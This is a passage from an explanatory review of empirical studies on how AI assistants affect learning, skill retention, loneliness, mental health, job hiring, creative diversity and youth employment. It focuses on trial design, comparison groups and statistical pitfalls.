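Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 earlier trials that compared students who had used AI with students who had never had it, testing both groups without AI. The average gain was 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). But individual estimates range from −0.19, for GPT Base, to 0.86, so the average is a poor guide to the effect in any particular classroom. Several of the larger gains also come from trials with about a hundred students or fewer, and small trials are more likely to be published when their results are striking.

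The design of the tutor explains some of the variation. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered learners towards different uses of the same AI tool, and in four of them the learners who had to do more of the thinking scored higher later. Four of the six left the assistant unchanged and gave learners written guidance, a sequence of prompts to follow or a requirement to take notes. The other two changed the assistant itself. The Turkish trial found a benefit, but a trial at the Technical University of Munich did not. Students in the Munich trial did a programming exercise with a tutor that had built-in support, with unrestricted ChatGPT or without AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the group without AI, but neither learned more.

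Holding back help can even be a mistake. In Berlin, 334 students studied economics texts, some of them with an AI tutor. Students who could use the tutor throughout gained 0.34 standard deviations more than those with the text alone. Those who had to read for ten minutes first gained 0.13 more, which was not statistically significant. Perhaps explanations help most when someone is reading about an unfamiliar subject, and answers harm learning most when the purpose of the exercise is to work them out. That would fit the results from Middlebury and Turkey, but no trial here tested it by varying the kind of task.

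A teacher's presence may matter as much as the software. In Sierra Leone, teachers decided how to fit the tool into a lesson. In Nigeria, teachers guided pupils through after-school sessions with Microsoft Copilot, and the trial found gains of 0.21 to 0.24 standard deviations in English. These trials estimate the effect of the teacher and the software together, so they don't show what a pupil would gain from using the same chatbot alone. If the comparison pupils in Nigeria had no after-school class, the estimate there also includes the effect of extra lessons.

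What a result means depends on what the AI was compared with, since a textbook is easier to outperform than a human tutor. The Eedi trial suggests that supervised AI can match human tutors, which is impressive. But as Contractor and Reyes point out, the trial compared AI with other kinds of help, human tutoring and prewritten hints, so it can't show how much an AI tutor adds to ordinary schooling.

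Duration alone explains little, since unaided scores rose after 35 minutes at Middlebury and did not rise after several weeks of the proof course. It matters more whether learners can stop early. Learning depends on both the time spent and how much a person learns in that time:

total learning = learning per hour × hours

If an assistant raises learning per hour by 20% but students use it to cut their study time by 30%, total learning falls by 16% (1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84). Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same 35 minutes, so they measured only learning per hour, and they warn against concluding that widespread AI use will raise learning overall.

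*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) suggests that the second factor is falling. It compares maths word problems, which are easy to hand to a chatbot, with problems based on graphs, which are harder to hand over. After ChatGPT's release, high school and college students spent less and less time on word problems, while their time on graph problems stayed stable. The study is observational and infers AI use from the timing, and FutureEd notes that it has not been peer reviewed. However, time on word problems relative to graph problems had been rising slightly before ChatGPT, which makes a coincidence less likely.

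### Losing a skill one already has

The trials above mostly concern people who fail to acquire a skill. Experienced professionals might also lose a skill through disuse. This is harder to study because the loss could take months or years, and few hospitals would randomly assign their doctors to risk it.

The most cited case is a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. After several centres introduced AI to help spot growths, doctors detected fewer of them in examinations without AI than they had before. Liu and colleagues count it among the largely correlational evidence, since the study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI.

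A change in patients could produce the same pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors find growths in 40% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk ones. Before AI arrives, half of the patients are high-risk, and the detection rate is 30%. Afterwards, doctors use AI for most of the high-risk patients, who now make up only a fifth of those examined without it. The rate without AI falls to

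0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 20% = 24%

although no doctor has lost any skill. To rule this out, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have all of them examine the same recorded procedures unaided.

Other evidence on professionals is mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite research in which senior patent lawyers worked better unaided after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. They also cite evidence that customer support agents may have learned from their AI assistant.

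Studies that test only successful people can miss losses of skill among everyone else. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, examined competitive programmers' practice records for signs of AI use, such as getting problems right first time more often. Among newcomers who reached a major contest that bans AI, those whose records shifted more towards these signs tended to do better without AI. Yao's explanation is that qualifying for the contest filters out people who let AI replace their practice. A hospital that tested only the doctors it had promoted could miss losses of skill for the same reason.

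### If the assistant is always available

All these tests remove the assistant, which many people expect to keep using. Few accountants do long division by hand, and this doesn't count against their work. This objection is sound if a developer claims only that its assistant helps people get work done, and a fair test of that claim leaves the assistant on. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described doing work with AI that had previously been beyond them. An unaided test would not measure that work, even if it was good. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial may likewise never need to remember Trio's commands.

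The objection that people will always have the assistant fails for any claim that an assistant teaches, because that is a claim about what the learner can do without it. The objection is also weak where one skill is the foundation for another. Liu and colleagues argue that a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra even with a calculator. Their own trials don't test this, because they studied adults for only a quarter of an hour. People can also lose access to an assistant when an exam bans it, a subscription lapses, or a company withdraws the model they rely on.

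The hardest cases are jobs in which a person has to check the assistant's work. If 100 of an assistant's 1,000 answers are wrong, someone who catches two thirds of the errors misses about 33, and someone who catches half misses 50. If the assistant improves until only ten answers are wrong, they miss about three and five. The objection therefore gets stronger for routine work as assistants improve, but two extra mistakes in a thousand answers would still matter in prescribing drugs. The large gap on debugging questions in Shen and Tamkin's trial is a reason for concern, although their quiz did not measure how well people supervise an assistant in practice.

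A trial could directly measure whether unaided skill helps people catch an assistant's mistakes. After practising with or without AI, everyone would take one test alone and another with an assistant whose answers include planted mistakes. If people who practised without AI scored higher alone but caught no more of the mistakes than those who practised with it, their extra skill would be of little use for checking an assistant's work.

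## Loneliness and mental health, against different comparison groups

Researchers have to ask people how they feel to measure loneliness or depression, whereas they can measure what a pupil has learned with an exam taken without the assistant. Many people look for help when they feel worst, so they would often feel somewhat better a month later anyway.

*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a New York pilot programme that reported a decline in loneliness among nearly 1,000 older adults who talked to an AI chatbot. The decline alone doesn't show that the chatbot helped.

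A chatbot's measured effect on loneliness depends on what the comparison group does. In an invented example, loneliness falls by 1 point among people who wait for help, 3 points among people who keep a diary, 3 among people who talk to a chatbot and 6 among people who talk to someone new. A study could correctly report that the chatbot reduced loneliness by 2 points more than waiting, by the same amount as keeping a diary, or by 3 points less than talking to someone new.

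### Compared with a waiting list

People in a waiting-list comparison group get the tool only after the study ends. This comparison is the most favourable to a developer because the people who get the tool at the start also get attention, something new to try and a reason to expect improvement.

Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, recruited 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild distress through Facebook and Instagram ads. A random half got free access to Mindsurf, an app with a mood diary, guided exercises and a chatbot trained in cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The other half got access six months later.

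Over those six months, the women with access scored 0.29 standard deviations better on an index of depression, anxiety, stress and well-being. Half of them had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of the women waiting for access. They also felt less isolated and were less likely to have severe depression. However, the trial was too small to rule out the rare severe harms described in case reports.

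The women used Mindsurf for only about four hours in total, on average, and fewer than 10% were still using it at six months. The effect on mental health at that point was still 0.25 standard deviations, so retention was a poor measure of the app's benefit. The women were randomly assigned either three or six months of access. The longer access raised use by 39% but brought no further benefit.

People who get a free app may say they feel better out of politeness. To test this, Angelucci and colleagues told a random subset of participants the study's main hypothesis, and the effects were no larger in that group. The women with access also slept about ten minutes longer, based on their reported bedtimes and wake times, which are harder to skew than mood ratings. Politeness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

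The difference in therapy use is harder to interpret. Women with access were 35% more likely to have seen a therapist in the past month, and the researchers suggest that the app made therapy more useful or easier to seek. But people who know that help is coming sometimes put off looking for it elsewhere. If some of the waiting women did so, the waiting list would explain part of the gap. The trial also can't show how much the chatbot contributed, because the women got the diary and exercises along with it.

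The evidence for Flourish, an app for students, is weaker. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), Cachia, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use it for six weeks or wait. By the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those who waited, by 0.33 standard deviations. They also reported slightly less loneliness and slightly more belonging and resilience. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change detectably.

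Loneliness fell over the semester both among students with the Flourish app and among those on the waiting list, but it fell faster among those with the app. Without the waiting-list group, the whole decline would have looked like an effect of Flourish.

The team tested 12 main outcomes, and the p-values of the six significant ones all lie between 0.02 and 0.05. None would remain significant after a standard correction for testing that many outcomes. Two authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and holds shares. The authors without such ties led recruitment and data collection, which is a real safeguard, but no independent team has repeated the result.

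*First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (Dartmouth, 2025) reports on a trial in which 106 people with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder used Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth researchers built to deliver therapy. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among those with depression. That figure overstates Therabot's effect because it measures change over time, and people on the trial's waiting list also improved. They improved less than the people who used Therabot, and the difference between the groups was significant.

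### Compared with another activity

An active comparison group gets something else to do or look forward to, so comparing against it inflates the apparent benefit less than comparing against a waiting list does. In the UK AI Security Institute's advice trial, for example, people who chatted about hobbies felt as good a few weeks later as people who received personal advice.

*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *JAMA Network Open* trial of 400 Americans from ethnic minorities who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got a chatbot about maternal health, and the others got a children's book every month. A year later, anxiety differed by 0.10 points on a 21-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.96) and depression by −0.23 points on a 27-point scale (−1.05 to 0.59). These intervals rule out an average improvement much larger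 than one point. In the Mexican trial, depression improved by about one and a half points on a very similar scale.

An earlier trial of new mothers seems to contradict the year-long trial. 2 Minute Medicine's *Mental health chatbot Woebot shown to help with postpartum depression and anxiety* describes large improvements over six weeks in a trial of 184 women, who either used Woebot or waited for it. Comparison with a waiting list may have made Woebot look more effective than it is, but two other differences probably matter more. All the women in the Woebot trial had screened positive for symptoms, so they had more room to improve, and Woebot delivers cognitive behavioural therapy. The chatbot in the year-long trial appears to be Rosie, whose registration Syfrah reproduces. Its makers describe it as a question-and-answer tool for new mothers, and such a tool can answer questions well without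 treating depression.

A trial can also include both a waiting list and an established treatment. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports on 995 distressed university students who got an AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a place on a waiting list. The first two columns show how the AI group differed from each of the other groups after 12 weeks. Subtracting one from the other gives a rough estimate of how group therapy compared with the waiting list.

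| Outcome | AI compared with waiting | AI compared with group therapy | Group therapy compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (lower is better) | −2.15 | −2.17 | +0.02 |
| Well-being (higher is better) | +9.16 | +5.72 | +3.44 |
| Life satisfaction (higher is better) | +2.58 | +1.19 | +1.39 |

The AI platform reduced anxiety more than group therapy did, but on this measure group therapy did no better than being on a waiting list. The result is encouraging for the platform, but it is little evidence of how the platform would compare with therapy that works. Without the waiting-list group, a reader could easily have concluded that AI outperforms an effective treatment.

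### Compared with a person

In a two-week University of British Columbia (UBC) study, 296 first-semester students exchanged daily messages with a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted daily with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) puts their reduction in loneliness at about 9%, compared with about 2% for both the chatbot and journal groups.

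Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, suspects that students missed the chance to give support in return. This fits the finding that students responded in kind more often to a person, but the trial did not vary how much support they could give, so the explanation remains a guess.

The human partners also had advantages that no chatbot could match. A fellow student can become a friend to have lunch with, and PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* notes that the pairs first met in person. It also notes that the students were only mildly lonely. For somebody who is housebound and has no such partner, the comparison with the journal is more relevant.

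Because the trial had no group that did nothing, that comparison doesn't show that Sam was useless or harmful. Journaling and chatting might both have helped a little, or the 2% might be the usual decline over a first semester, like the one among the Flourish students on the waiting list.

### Feeling better after a chat

Students in the UBC trial felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after journaling, but ended up no less lonely. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) found that a session with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. De Freitas also advises Flourish and owns shares in the company. The two results are compatible because his team measured relief around the time of the conversation, while UBC measured loneliness after two weeks.

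A chat can make someone feel better right afterwards and still leave their average mood for the day almost unchanged, or even lower. Suppose an evening chat improves someone's mood by 1 point for one of their 16 waking hours. Their average mood that day rises by 1/16, or about 0.06 points, which few questionnaires would pick up. If the chat also keeps them from a dinner with friends that would have improved their mood by 1 point for three hours, their average is 2/16, or about 0.13 points, lower than if they had gone, even though they would truthfully say that they felt better after the chat.

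*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) asked a random half of its participants in France to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. Osmonbekov gives the total as 12,365 people. Those assigned to talk to AI rated their personal AI conversations as more pleasant than the control group did, but they became lonelier and less satisfied with life, felt more depressed and ate more dinners alone.

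The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), listed loneliness and life satisfaction as main outcomes before the conversations began, so the researchers did not choose them after seeing harmful results. It also shows that the team planned a sample large enough to detect effects as small as 0.06 standard deviations. In a sample that large, a consistent and statistically significant harm can still be slight for the average person.

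The comparison also leaves the cause unclear. One group had to discuss personal matters every day, while the other was not asked to think about theirs. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, but a month of daily diary entries about the same grievances might do so too. A third group assigned to write about personal matters without AI would have helped separate the effect of the chatbot from that of dwelling on one's problems.

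### One way of using a chatbot compared with another

In a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave every participant ChatGPT, and 981 people finished. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. These assignments had no significant overall effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

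Splitting 981 people three ways leaves 327 in each group. By the 16/d² rule, a comparison between two groups of this size can reliably detect effects of about 0.22 standard deviations or more, so the trial could easily have missed effects of the size later studies found.

The trial's better-known result is that heavier users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on ChatGPT. This comparison was not randomised, since participants decided how long to talk. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not solve the problem, because a breakup in the second week, for example, might make someone both feel lonelier and use ChatGPT more.

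Cathy Mengying Fang herself warned against concluding that more use necessarily harms people. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, she points out that the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made anybody more or less lonely.

Following people for longer does not fully settle whether chatbot use causes loneliness. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month survey of 2,149 adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness predicted later use of chatbots for companionship, and that use predicted later loneliness. Each may cause the other, but a long illness or a move to a new city could still cause both.

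### Taking the assistant away

People who have never used a chatbot are getting harder to find, and a new user's first month may not resemble their third year. A deactivation experiment avoids both problems by asking regular users to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned some to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest, the control group, to do so for one day. They hoped that having both groups agree to abstain would make their expectations more alike and discourage the control group from dropping out.

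After two weeks without AI, participants' loneliness had fallen by 0.10 standard deviations more than the control group's. They also saw other people in person more and felt better supported. Their emotional state, general psychological well-being and working time did not change significantly.

An effect of 0.10 is small. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The reported p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.19. Zhao and colleagues planned the study to detect an effect of 0.3. If the true effect were 0.05, the result would have been significant only if chance raised the estimate to about 0.09 or more.

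With an effect this small, the details of the study matter a great deal.

| | 14 days without AI | One day without AI |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 306 | 319 |
| Payment for abstaining | $80 | $5.71 |
| Completed the final survey | 85.9% | 74.3% |
| Fully complied, of those who completed it | 81.4% | 91.6% |

A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites in Chrome and checked participants' ChatGPT history for messages from any device, including their phones. But it could not detect the use of other assistants on a phone. That use would be known only if participants reported it, and reporting it could cost them $80.

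The difference in pay probably helps to explain why fewer people left the two-week group. If the additional people who left the control group were those whose loneliness was improving most, their absence would make that group look worse than it was. For this to produce the whole difference of 0.10, with no effect from abstaining, the additional leavers would need to have improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than those who stayed, which seems unlikely. But a gap of only about 0.08 would make the result lose statistical significance.

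The team had preregistered a simpler analysis comparing the final survey with the first, but their main analysis uses all the surveys during the two weeks and adjusts for demographics. They disclose the change and report that a version of the planned comparison, weighted to allow for dropout, gave estimates of similar size and direction. This is reassuring about the size of the effect, but less so about whether the result would have passed the test they originally set.

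Two weeks after the experiment, when people could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16, with an interval from about 0.03 to 0.30. Because the interval is this wide and fewer people answered, this does not show that the benefit grew. The two-week group also said they were still using much less AI than the control group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, ChatGPT use did not differ significantly between the groups. The two-week group may have cut down on other assistants, or the records may have been too variable to show a difference. But if people overstated how much they had cut down, perhaps because they had just taken part in a study about quitting, they could also have overstated how much less lonely they felt.

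Social media experiments show how many people it takes to measure effects of this size. PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You* (2025) reports that leaving Facebook improved emotional well-being by 0.060 standard deviations and leaving Instagram by 0.041. The AI experiment's follow-up estimate for emotional state was larger, at 0.076, but with 442 people it was far from statistically significant. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a break from AI affects mood about as much as a break from Facebook.

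### Why stopping is not starting in reverse

Even if the deactivation experiment were perfect, starting to use ChatGPT might not make people lonelier by 0.10, because the experiment studied people who already used it. Suppose 1,000 adults all get an assistant. Three hundred become regular users, and each becomes lonelier by 0.2 standard deviations. The other 700 soon stop using it and are unaffected. An access trial would correctly find an average increase of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, while a deactivation experiment, which would recruit only from the 300, would correctly find a decrease of 0.2.

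Regular users are unusual in other ways too. People who found that an assistant made them miserable may have already given it up, so a deactivation experiment would miss them. Those who can't imagine working without an assistant may refuse to take part, as METR's programmers did. Zhao and colleagues admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, so their result may not apply to the most committed users.

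Habits also take time to form and to undo. Someone who has had an assistant for three years may have lost the habit of asking their mother for recipes, which a new user still has. Participants who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, but those who used it more each day did not benefit more. This fits the idea that habits change slowly, but the study did not assign account age, and early adopters may differ from latecomers in other ways.

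Giving up a tool may also affect people in ways that never having had it would not. Some participants asked family or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from ChatGPT, though only 7.7% of the two-week group's written answers mentioned this, and 42.3% described little or no change in their social lives. Finishing a two-week challenge can also be satisfying in itself, and at the follow-up the group felt more competent and more in control of their lives. A control group that gave up something else for two weeks, such as online games, would show how much of the benefit comes from giving up AI specifically.

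Companies and schools deciding whether to introduce an assistant need studies that follow new users long enough for habits to form. A deactivation experiment is more useful to someone who already uses ChatGPT every day and wonders whether to take a break.

### Results that still conflict

The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Mindsurf can help distressed women more than waiting does, while a friendly chatbot helps students no more than keeping a journal does. AI companions can relieve loneliness for an evening without reducing it over two weeks. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, heavy users can be the loneliest even if the type of conversation makes no difference to loneliness.

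The French result is harder to reconcile with those from Mexico and the American colleges. All three trials lasted at least four weeks and compared people who had AI conversations with people who carried on without the new tool or task. Loneliness rose in France, but Mindsurf and Flourish seemed to reduce it. This may be because Mindsurf's chatbot directs people to exercises and Flourish encourages them to contact others, whereas the French participants talked to whichever AI they liked. But the Mexican women were also distressed and had volunteered for help, while the French team recruited from an online panel of the general population and told people to have conversations that many may not have wanted.

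No trial has separated these explanations. Researchers could do so by recruiting both distressed people and people who feel fine, then randomly assigning members of each group to a structured app, free conversation with a general assistant, or a daily diary. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on the UBC study, thinks AI companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly. Isolated people have fewer dinners with friends for a chatbot to displace, so the French result may not apply to them. Loneliness declined in the New York pilot, but without a comparison group, the pilot can't show whether the companion helped.

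## People other than the user, and society as a whole

If somebody skips dinner with friends to talk to a chatbot, the friends miss out too, but a loneliness trial measures only its participants. Multiplying the average benefit per user by the number of users therefore doesn't measure the benefit to society. The calculation is also wrong if one user's benefit is lost when millions of others have the same assistant.

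An ordinary trial similarly assumes that giving one participant the assistant does not change another participant's outcome, which statisticians call no interference. This assumption fails in job hunting, where applicants compete for the same jobs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 equally good people apply for ten jobs, so each has a 10% chance. Researchers give a random half of them an assistant that polishes their letters, and employers then fill eight of the ten jobs from that half. The chance of getting a job rises to 16% for people with the assistant and falls to 4% for those without it.

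The trial would report a gain of 12 percentage points. But there are still only ten jobs, and half of that gap comes from the comparison group, whose chance fell from 10% to 4%. If all 100 people get the assistant, everyone is back at 10%. To write this down, Y(1) and Y(0) need a second number, the share of applicants who have the assistant:

trial result = mean of [Y(1, 0.5) − Y(0, 0.5)] = 16% − 4% = 12 points

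effect of giving it to everyone = mean of [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)] = 10% − 10% = 0

Spillovers can also hide a benefit. If programmers with an assistant fix bugs in code that the comparison group also uses, both groups speed up and the gap between them shrinks.

### When every letter is a good letter

Writing help seems to get individual applicants hired. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, ran a trial with nearly half a million people on an online job platform. Those who got writing help were 8% more likely to get a job, and employers were no less satisfied with them. Since both groups were looking for work in the same market, some of their extra hires may have come at the expense of other applicants.

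Polished letters can also make it harder for employers to choose. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that doing something difficult can reveal ability if able people find it easier. Suppose half of all applicants are able, and 80% of them write a letter tailored to the job, compared with 20% of the others. Then 80% of tailored letters come from able applicants. Once everybody sends one, the figure falls to 50%, the same as the share of able people among all applicants, so a tailored letter no longer helps the employer identify them.

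Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs such as building a website by sending a brief proposal with their price. They used the platform's internal records of about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to mid-2024. A language model scored how well each proposal fitted the job, for example whether the writer had understood the task's goal. Click records showed how long applicants took to apply after opening the job post.

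Before ChatGPT was released, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised an applicant's chances of being hired as much as lowering their bid by $26, on jobs with bids of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because it reflected effort, which predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After the release, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person they hired would finish. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

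To estimate how this affects hiring, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market with no informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and wages fall by 5%. Employers are about as well off as before, because they get less able workers but pay them less. The total value to employers and workers falls by only 1%.

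The 19% and 14% are outputs of a simulation, not changes observed on Freelancer.com. The simulation deliberately leaves out everything else AI changed, including how well people code. Employers in it also have no new way to judge applicants, such as a short test. The platform's raw figures show smaller changes. After ChatGPT's release, the share of jobs that led to a hire was 97% of its earlier level, and the completion rate was 99% of its earlier level. Employers may still have been choosing less able people without much effect on the completion rate, because a weak programmer with an AI assistant can finish jobs they couldn't have finished before.

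Applicants faced more competition. The average job attracted 63 applications instead of 29, and each application was less than half as likely to win the job. AI may not explain all of that growth, but faster writing makes it easier to apply for many jobs. In *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, from the Tuck School of Business, Galdin describes employers receiving around 60 applications within a few minutes.

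A second team, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), studied the platform's writing tool in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. They report that 62% of eligible users tried it and that it helped write 17% of all cover letters. Access to the tool raised an applicant's chance of hearing back. But across the market, the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply fell by 51%, and employers gave more weight to past work. Newcomers have no past work, so they may lose most from this change even though the tool improves their letters.

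The individual user may not benefit either. In *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that matter little to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good human-written letters more.

### Better stories that resemble one another

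If writers all ask the same assistant for ideas, their work can become less varied as a whole. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write a story of about eight sentences. Some wrote alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Another 600 people judged the stories.

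Judges rated stories by writers with access to five AI ideas 8.1% more novel than stories by people writing alone. Writers who had scored low on a separate creativity test got most of the benefit. But the stories written with access to AI ideas were also more similar to one another, so people who read many of them get less variety, even though the individual stories are slightly better.

How much this matters depends on whether the goal is a good average result or at least one success. Suppose ten teams look for a cure, and each has a 20% chance of finding one. If their ideas are independent, the chance that at least one team succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. An assistant that raises each team's chance to 30% but gives all ten the same idea lowers that chance to 30%. Real assistants make people's ideas overlap only partly, but even partial overlap offsets some of the benefit of raising each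 team's chance.

Later studies have also found a loss of variety, though not all have. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*, reanalysed earlier experiments and found less variety with ChatGPT in 37 of 45 comparisons. In one task, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan, and nine independently called theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle". By contrast, Ashkinaze and colleagues, in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, showed over 800 people ideas from both ChatGPT and earlier participants. When a high share of the ideas came from AI, the group's own ideas became more varied and individual creativity did not change.

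In *Using Generative AI Personas Increases Collective Diversity in Human Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) repeated the story experiment with plot ideas from ten artificial personas that differed in background and taste. Stories based on these ideas were as varied as stories written without AI. So the sameness seems to come largely from giving everybody similar suggestions, which a developer can change. No user would notice the problem, though, because each sees only their own story.

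### Comparing whole groups and markets

To measure spillovers, researchers can randomly assign whole towns, schools or companies instead of individuals. They learn more if they also vary the share of people in each place who get the treatment. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) used this design to test help for young, educated jobseekers in France. The researchers divided the country into 235 areas and offered the help to none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the eligible people in each. After eight months, people with the offer were more likely to have a stable job than people without it in the same area. But some of that gain came from taking jobs that people without the offer would otherwise have got, particularly where jobs were scarce. The programme seems to have had very little net benefit, which a trial within a single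 area would have missed. The same design would suit a study of AI-written job applications.

It assumes that spillovers stay inside an area, which is doubtful for online work. It also needs far more people, since neighbours resemble each other and each extra neighbour adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people per area and ρ measures how alike they are. With 100 people per area and a ρ of only 0.02, a trial needs about three times as many people.

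Companies rarely let researchers decide who gets a tool, but they often introduce it in stages. *Generative AI at Work* used such a rollout to compare customer support agents who already had the assistant with colleagues still waiting for it. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way and that the waiting agents were not affected by their colleagues' use of it. If faster colleagues had left them fewer or different customers, the comparison would have been misleading. There is also no comparison group once everyone has the tool.

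Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and OpenAI blocked it there for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries before and after the ban. Their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used data on over 8,000 people and found that Italians' output fell by around 50% for two working days and then recovered. Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used data on more than 36,000 people and found instead that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks.

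A ban applies to people regardless of how well they were about to do, which makes it almost as useful as random assignment. But researchers have to assume that nothing else changed in Italy that week and that people obeyed the ban, and the first paper found a rise in the use of tools for getting round the block. Like the study that paid people to give up ChatGPT, a ban also can't show the effect of never having had it.

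Existing tax and payroll records are often the best data on how AI affects a whole workforce. They cover nearly everyone and don't rely on people's impressions, but they rarely show who uses AI. Researchers therefore either link the records to a survey of AI use or estimate each occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work a language model could do or speed up. The choice of method strongly affects the evidence on jobs.

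### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known study of AI and employment is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026). Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analysed American payroll records from the company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and followed employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026.

The researchers found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap. Employers hired fewer young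 people but did not dismiss more of them, and base pay hardly changed.

The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where they use it to support their own work, young people's employment did not fall in the same way. This fits the idea that AI is replacing some beginners, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the decline.

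They have good reasons for this caution. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for education narrows the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 to 9 percentage points. The adjustment may remove a real effect of AI, if AI is best at what universities teach, or the effect of something else that happened to graduates. In a national survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was only about 2 points, with an interval that includes zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll data.

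The timing of the decline is another difficulty. The Decoder's *New study disrupts the narrative that ChatGPT's launch triggered a job decline* describes research by Morgan Frank and colleagues, who found that job prospects in occupations exposed to AI began to worsen in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's launch. These occupations had boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that this correction was complete by November 2022, and that young workers in the most exposed occupations have since lost about another 17 points relative to those in the least exposed. A correction should have stopped at the level before the boom, so the further loss makes a temporary cause less likely. It doesn't count against a lasting cause other than AI.

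The economists Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, propose such a cause. Remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so employers may prefer experienced people. It also affects mostly the same desk jobs as AI. Across occupations, the two kinds of exposure have a rank correlation of 0.77. If remote work cut the share of new hires going to beginners by 5 percentage points and AI did nothing, a study that ignored remote work would still attribute roughly

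0.77 × 5 ≈ 3.9 points

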